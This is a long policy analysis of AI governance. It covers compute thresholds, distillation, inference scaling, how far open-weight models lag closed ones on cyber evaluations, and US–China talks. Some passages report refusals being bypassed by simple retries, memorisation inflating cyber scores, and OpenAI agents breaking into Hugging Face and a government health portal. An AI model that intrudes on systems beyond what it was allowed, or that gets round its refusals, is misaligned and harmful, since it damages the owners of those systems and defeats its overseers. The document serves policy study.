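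Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied how much compute researchers needed to develop 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could repeat in 28 hours. Nine of the innovations required almost no computation, although some of the nine needed many chips for a short time. Even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, researchers could still have developed about half of the 36.

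Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments and many later tests on large models. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that those tests matter, because a method can look unimpressive until someone tries it at scale. The two studies are compatible if small clusters are enough to invent a method but large ones are often needed to find out how well it works. The compute used to develop new methods is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap near that level might slow research.

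In a later paper, *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) accepted that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. He suggested tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This would be much more intrusive than inspecting data centres, and a government that refused to open its military data centres would probably also refuse to open its secret research programmes.

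### What DeepSeek's training cost includes

The best-known claim of cheap training concerns DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company released in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips but much the same peak speed for AI training. At 40 per cent of that speed, the run comes to:

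2,788,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. It is also close to the 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for a later version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, so the claim about the training run itself is plausible.

The $5.576 million covers only that run. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and the rental price used to calculate it does not show what DeepSeek paid for its cluster of 2,048 chips. The company later said that turning V3 into R1, the reasoning model that alarmed investors in January 2025, had cost $294,000 on top of the cost of V3.

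A newcomer could not have produced V3 for $6 million, because it would have had to do the research first. But DeepSeek published its methods, so the next developer can skip much of that work. Earlier spending on research also makes no difference to a compute threshold that counts only the training of the finished model. V3's training used less than half the compute at which the European Union's threshold applies.

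### Distillation and the disputes over it

Better algorithms may not explain such savings on their own. Epoch AI's essay pointed out that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. A tenfold efficiency gain each year would imply a million-fold improvement over that period, yet the two models' designs are not very different. The essay suggested that much of the improvement came from better training data, including text generated by other models.

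Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The reduction looks that large because the calculation excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude it, so a developer could distil a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP into one that falls below the threshold.

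Distillation requires a teacher model that already has the capability, so it is better for catching up than for advancing the frontier. One commenter on MIRI's analysis saw this as good news for regulators. If cheap models depend on expensive ones, an agency that controls the expensive ones has some influence over the rest. That influence lasts only while strong teacher models remain private and their developers stop customers from collecting their answers to train others.

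Developers have found this difficult. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms forbid, but it did not publish the evidence. DeepSeek later said that R1 had not learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained answers those models had written. In February 2026 Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax.

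These disputes are hard for outsiders to resolve because the accuser has the records of who used its model and the accused has the training data. An inspectorate with access to both could compare them, but it would need the cooperation of the American and Chinese governments.

### More compute after training

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute to run it (inference compute). Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length before they answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argued that this threatens the whole approach of regulating models by their training compute.

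Ord used a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. Suppose someone trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference compute, which is four tenfold increases:

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (10²⁶·⁸). The research behind the rule gives a range of 0.5 to 1, so the result could be from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Across that range, a model well below the European threshold would perform like one trained with at least ten times the threshold.

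Ord noted that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more compute brings no improvement. He doubted that a model like GPT-4, given 100,000 times the usual compute, could make good use of most of it. But developers were improving the techniques quickly, and OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model without reaching a plateau. Extra reasoning helps most with long tasks and with tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

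Barnett suggested another reason for optimism in his 2026 paper. If a dangerous use needs a great deal of inference compute, it may be possible only on large clusters that an agency already monitors. Ord similarly argued that stolen and open-weight models become less useful to a thief or a small group if each answer is expensive to produce.

How much this helps depends on how many answers someone needs. Consider a model with 100 billion parameters whose normal answer is 1,000 tokens long. At two operations per parameter per token, that answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one with 10,000 times the compute takes 2 × 10¹⁸. A single server with eight H100s could produce the larger answer in about ten minutes at the speeds assumed for training, or in under two hours at a tenth of those speeds. Producing a million of these answers a day would take about 58,000 H100s at the faster speed. Monitoring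 large clusters could therefore reveal an attempt to automate research or cyberattacks on a huge scale, but not someone trying to solve one dangerous problem.

Ord considered adding a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to make good use of extra inference compute. Regulators would then have to judge how a developer trained a model as well as how much compute the training used. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would be harder still, because the same model could be above it for one user and below it for another.

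Developers can also use inference compute during training. They can let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers more quickly, and then repeat the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in a similar way. It played against itself, using a search through possible moves, and learned to predict the results of that search. Ord thought this method might lead to explosive growth in capabilities. It would at least move much of the computing back into the developer's own data centres before release, where inspectors could count it if the rules required it.

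### Thresholds in law

The European Commission can apply the AI Act's rules on systemic risk to a model below the Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It can also change the threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that the Act contains no formula for doing so. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically.

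President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. California then adopted the same training threshold in a frontier AI law signed in September 2025. The law counts later fine-tuning and other major modifications towards the total, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by dividing training into stages.

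Efficiency gains have already loosened the European Union's compute threshold, and raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP would loosen it further. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year from 2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027 would match one that needed 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2024. A developer could then stay below the new threshold and still train a model far more capable than any that existed when the Act was adopted. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability as in 2024, the EU would have to lower it to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by 2027, which 107 H100s could reach in 100 days.

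## How quickly do frontier capabilities reach everyone else?

On most recent tests, the best open-weight models can do what the best closed models could do three to seven months earlier. (A closed model is one that customers use over the internet while its developer keeps the parameters private.) This delay, called the capability lag, limits how long an agency's restrictions on a closed model can work.

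The spread of a model to new holders (diffusion) is easy to confuse with its use (adoption). A closed model can have millions of users without spreading, since only its developer holds it. Airbnb has adopted Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, although the company says that most of its AI work runs on American models. Such adoption worries American officials who fear dependence on China. An agency trying to prevent a cyberattack has to worry about diffusion, because one skilled attacker with one copy is enough to carry out an attack.

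### What an agency loses when someone publishes a model

Suppose inspectors find that a new model can break into company networks. If the model is closed, its developer can watch for suspicious requests, block them, ban the people who send them and, if necessary, withdraw the model. A developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the model's weights (its parameters), according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

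When a developer releases a model's weights, it first loses control over copies. Barnett put the weights of the leading open models at about 1 terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download at 1 gigabit per second. The developer cannot delete the copies that others have downloaded.

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but once the weights are published, users can often reverse this training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers didn't need to do this, because the model complied after they tried again a few times.

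Finally, inspecting chips stops being useful. Barnett estimated that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a 1-terabyte model. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, they would draw about 18 kilowatts. An inspectorate that could find every 4-megawatt cluster would still have no chance of finding one this small.

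The hardware requirement also keeps falling. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year, according to the summary in its *Open-weight models*.

Barnett thinks a dangerous model is very difficult to contain even before anyone publishes it. Training normally leaves copies on many chips and saves intermediate versions. If a government said it had deleted the model, other governments could not reliably check. He therefore argues for preventing anyone from training such models, because the alternative is to monitor every cluster large enough to run them.

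### How far behind are the open models?

The most widely used estimates come from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index instead. The table shows these results alongside AISI's and those from some narrower tests by Epoch.

| Measured by | Test | Open-weight models | Capability lag |
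|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated attack on a network | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
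| Epoch AI | Understanding furniture assembly from photographs | Best tested, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber version of the Capabilities Index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

To get the four-month figure, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that open model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations.

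That is a generous test. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on the stricter test, though it might count as level with Gemini 3 Pro on the generous one, because both scores are uncertain by several points.

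The gap looks even larger when measured in points. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore close to the shortest lag that Epoch's data can support.

Epoch gave two further reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and Epoch can't score a model without enough public results. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suggested that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well to new kinds of task. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but AISI's results fit his view, since GLM-5.2 was further behind on the long simulated attack than on the short tasks.

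The change from three months to four doesn't show that open models are falling behind, because Epoch AI's earlier average covered nearly three years and the later one only five months. In cyber capabilities, AISI found that open-weight models were catching up, after those from the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

### Has an open-weight model matched Claude Mythos Preview?

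AISI's study is the most useful for an agency because it measured a dangerous capability directly. The 70 short tasks tested skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, at levels from novice to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older.

For the longer test, AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber capability even when it was released. AISI treated this comparison as weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks.

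AISI warned against applying its results beyond cyber capabilities, so an agency worried about biological weapons can't assume that it would have four months, or seven. AISI also said that the results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the most recent jumps at the frontier. It had seen some of the largest in April 2026, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has kept out of general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

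Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If the lag of four to seven months had held, an open-weight model would have matched it between early August and early November. The evaluations since then don't show that any did.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July, was the first candidate. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the most recent frontier models. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated network attack, but TechInformed pointed out that the network had no defenders who could detect or interrupt it. The model was much weaker at exploiting flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It never ran code of its own choosing in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models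 did so in 20 on average. The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2 also failed on all 41.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months, as Epoch estimates, GLM-5.3 would match the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave the model thirteen attack scenarios and that it completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The first closed model in which Irregular had seen similar progress was GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

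Irregular also found that some cyber scores can overstate a model's ability to discover flaws, because the model memorised code in training. In a separate test, it hid flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, sometimes by giving an early clue. Irregular had seen the same thing in closed models, so memorisation doesn't necessarily make the gap between open and closed models look smaller.

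The closest result came in November from Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* relayed a *WIRED* report on the test, which used two simulated company networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the objectives, compared with 81 per cent for GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a model that OpenAI offers only to approved users. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, the DeepSeek model scored 21 out of 31 and the OpenAI model scored 27.

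Vals did not compare DeepSeek with Mythos Preview, and two networks are a small sample. Still, the result suggests that open-weight models are much closer to the frontier at moving through a badly defended network than at breaking into well-tested software like Chrome. An agency that restricted "cyber-capable" models as a single category would be too late to contain the ability to move through badly defended networks, but might still be in time to contain the ability to break into well-tested software.

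### How the lag compares with the time it takes to build an agency

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's statute entered into force in July 1957, about 43 months later. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight developers could catch up with the current frontier six to ten times in that period. If governments waited for a dangerous capability to appear before negotiating a similar treaty, the capability would almost certainly spread before the agency opened.

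The comparison proves nothing more than that, because the IAEA is one case, and governments need not take as long to found an AI agency or wait for a dangerous model before they start. They also have to found the agency only once, while the lag before others catch up starts again with each new capability. Once an agency exists, that lag should be compared with the time it needs to test a model and issue an order.

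National governments can introduce pre-release reviews and export controls within a few months. An American executive order from June 2026 lets officials examine certain models during the 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). In October, China's Ministry of Commerce announced a rule requiring developers to register some exports of AI technology, and the rule took effect the same day. Agreements between governments take much longer, which is a reason to settle the agency's powers before anyone needs them.

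Speed is not enough, however, because an order to the first developer does not stop the second. Suppose Anthropic withholds a model at the agency's request, and six months later another company trains and publishes one with the same abilities. The agency has only delayed their release by six months. To prevent it, the agency would also have to restrict the second company, which would require the cooperation of that company's government. The lag does give inspectors time to work out which developers are getting close, and this is easier because few developers release strong open-weight models.

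According to an AI Frontiers article, what matters most about the time gained from export controls is how it is used. The same applies to the time a capability lag provides. The article also noted that if open models are good enough for most commercial, military and criminal purposes, there is no longer a small set of companies to control. Whether that matters to an agency depends on the harm it wants to prevent. It is already too late for an agency to control models that can write convincing fraud emails, but it may still be able to control models that can take over a fully updated browser.

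### What defenders can do in a few months

AISI described the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to repair weaknesses first. Anthropic tried this through Project Glasswing, a programme that gave Mythos Preview to a group of large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google.

Early results suggest that it helped, but they come second-hand, from a social media post, reproduced by Mediafax, about a new study. The study compared 13 of these companies with 267 Chinese technology companies that could not use the model. The 13 disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than expected. When the researchers compared them with 26 large companies outside China, the gain fell to about 40 per cent. Anthropic chose the participants, so they may have been better than most at using the model. The study counted only flaws that companies disclosed, which is weak evidence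 of how quickly computers became safer.

A fix for a software flaw doesn't protect users until it reaches them, and in October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to work out how to attack the versions people were still using. It produced working attacks on six releases, each needing only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An open-weight model doesn't have to be as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws if it can use published fixes to locate them.

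The same month brought so many disclosures of serious flaws that people began to call it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) presents the strain on the people repairing these flaws as a sign that "the system" was working. That may be right if the repairs arrive in time. But more disclosures also give attackers more fixes to study, and organisations that update slowly benefit less from the preparation time.

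Using a model at scale still takes a lot of compute, but attempting a cyberattack with one can be cheap. AISI estimated that one long run against its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Vals put an attempt with DeepSeek at $2 to $3. At $3 each, 10,000 attempts would cost $30,000, which an organised criminal group could easily afford.

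These are the prices companies charge to run the models, and a company could notice an attack and refuse to serve the customer. An attacker who wanted privacy would have to rent or buy servers, which would cost more, although a group with only a few targets would not need many servers.

### The case for letting developers publish

An agency that restricted open-weight models would also give up some of their benefits. AISI listed several of these benefits, though it also warned about the risks. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the developer. It can also adapt the model to its work and keep using it without the developer changing or withdrawing it. Some safety research, including work by one of AISI's own teams, is possible only with access to the weights.

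Open models can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems able to stop one attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, thought this overstated the benefit, because ransomware groups can change their methods in a week, faster than hospitals can change theirs.

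Papadatos has the better argument about hospitals, which rarely have engineers like Hugging Face's. But his conclusion that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" would not restrict most open models. Few of the benefits AISI listed require a model that can break into networks. An agency could test for a short list of dangerous capabilities and let developers publish models that lack them, although it would need access to each model before publication.

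### American policy on open weights

The United States does not have such a check. On 4 August 2026 the White House showed leading AI companies a voluntary framework for testing models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would leave out open-weight models. According to Xinhua, it covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, although officials may add open-weight models later if they become capable enough.

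The exemption for open-weight models makes some sense because dangerous capabilities have so far appeared first in closed models. But it also means that the government doesn't test open-weight models, which, unlike closed ones, nobody can withdraw once they are released. The framework doesn't cover Chinese models at all, and these include the strongest open-weight ones.

Washington has been reluctant to restrict these Chinese models in other ways. According to Hindustan Times, officials have discussed making American companies disclose their use of the models rather than banning them, partly because a ban could anger industry or Beijing. In August the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, and open-weight models were not among them (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

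American companies limit which model weights they publish. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched GPT-5 as a closed model. Epoch scored gpt-oss-120b 9 points lower than GPT-5, a larger gap than the 2026 average between open and closed models. Meta, which had published the weights of Llama 3.1, kept those of Muse Spark private in April 2026.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed giving AI companies an exemption they want from competition law, so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. The proposal is mainly meant to help the United States compete with China, but the tests would also give the country the kind of check before publication that an agency would need.

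### Chinese policy on open weights

China's government has supported open models and is now trying to control some of them. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, and some observers took this as a promise that Chinese developers would keep publishing their models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable. He thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two goals.

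On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce published draft export controls that cover model weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explained that a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model if the model met any of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

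The first condition would have covered no Chinese model at the time, since the largest known training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four models met the second, including Kimi K3. The third could cover many more, because the draft doesn't name a ranking. An international agency could use the same combination of conditions to cover models that a compute threshold misses, but it would first have to decide whose rankings to trust.

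The draft may not stop many releases. It does not cover technology that is already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reported that open-source AI would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account linked to Chinese state television, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the temporary registration for open release by 22 October. ChinaTalk saw a risk that other developers would hurry to publish large models before the rules became final. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reported that the ministry accepted comments until 15 November.

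A separate part of the draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Companies seem to have responded already. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

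If other Chinese developers follow Alibaba, the lag for everyone outside the leading companies could grow quickly, because so many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. That would help an agency, but it would depend on a decision that Beijing could reverse. Reducing a model's cyber abilities is also less reliable than keeping its weights private, because anyone with the weights may be able to restore some of those abilities with further training. Neither step affects GLM-5.3 or the DeepSeek models that people have already downloaded. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

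## Have the United States and China moved towards joining?

Since 2023 the United States and China have gone from attending the same AI summit to agreeing on a regular dialogue and a channel for incident warnings. Neither has publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

These steps differ greatly in what they require of a government. Attending a summit takes almost no effort. A dialogue takes more, because officials have to keep meeting and explain their policies to a rival. To share incident warnings, a government has to find out when its own developers lose control of a system, and then admit it. An agency that restricts frontier AI needs governments to accept inspection, which means letting outsiders check what developers are doing even when the developers don't want them to.

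| Date | Event | Level of buy-in | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Summit | A declaration that both signed |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Dialogue | Separate accounts, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Lima | Dialogue | A written understanding on nuclear weapons |
| July 2025 | China proposes a world AI organisation | None by the United States | American opposition to global governance of AI |
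| May 2026 | Beijing | Dialogue | An agreement to hold talks |
| September 2026 | Washington | Incident warnings, in principle | Separate texts that don't define an incident |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Incident warnings, in principle | Spoken commitments without details |

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to cooperate on understanding the risks, but didn't commit to any limits or inspections.

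American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva the following May. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* inferred that China saw such talks, much like earlier climate talks, mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

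After the first meeting, in Geneva, the American government said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese government said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Chip controls were therefore already an obstacle.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Before the 2026 talks began, Asia Society called the affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

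The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. An inspectorate would need a more dependable channel, because in two years a developer can build a large data centre and train a model in it.

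### Two views of a global body

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted it at that year's summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States. He said it could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai.

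China's willingness to host an organisation doesn't show that it would admit inspectors. Xi has mainly called for wider access to AI. As well as encouraging open source, he offered in July 2026 to help developing nations and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). An agency that restricted dangerous models would sometimes have to limit that access.

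The United States moved away from international bodies in 2025. In February it declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, although China signed it. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

He repeated the point a year later, just after his government had agreed to the dialogue with China, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). His objection to a central authority does not rule out an agreement between the two governments alone.

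### The agreement of September 2026

The new talks began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials held the first round in September, during wider trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

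Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and their governments published separate accounts, both quoted by ChinaTechNews in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both accounts described a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026".

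The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government kept using "AI". The difference is harmless in a dialogue but would matter a great deal in an inspection agreement, where both governments would need the same definition of a training run or a data centre.

Holding the talks alongside trade negotiations means they do not depend on a specialist office that the next president might close, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng already meet regularly. But a trade dispute could now interrupt the talks. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

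### What would count as an incident?

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and that it was unclear which incidents would trigger it or what each government would report.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said the channel would first require each government to have a domestic system that made large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about incidents, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel.

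The experts VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

Two incidents from 2026 show how much the choice of threshold matters. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Under Triolo's threshold, the United States would have told China about the Hugging Face break-in but perhaps not about the portal breach, which was in a third country. Under Chan's threshold, it might not have reported either incident.

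Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have more reason to report accidents, since a warning can keep the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack. A government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to announce it. The channel could therefore reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but it would not help either side catch the other cheating.

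A domestic reporting system would help a later agency by identifying developers and creating a record of their failures. But a government would still choose what to pass on, and the system would give warning only after something had gone wrong.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the next Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen, to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

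The exchange on testing is the part of his plan closest to an agency's work. But it need not give either government access to the other's models, and even sharing testing methods can be risky. Hatz described Ding's study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. For example, a good test for dangerous cyber capabilities might reveal which weaknesses its designers know how to exploit.

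Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account did not mention military decisions.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding on them. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

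No written statement after the talks included the understanding, as VOA pointed out. So nobody outside the meeting can tell which version Xi accepted. The leaders could put a military commitment in writing when they wanted to. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Even in writing, the AI understanding would govern how armed forces use AI and would not give anyone the right to supervise AI developers.

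Trump made a broader claim on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. It is also unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue separately from the summit.

### Both governments oppose limits

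The day before he announced the guardrails, Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". The two statements are easier to reconcile if he objects to rules made by international bodies but would accept some he negotiated with Xi himself.

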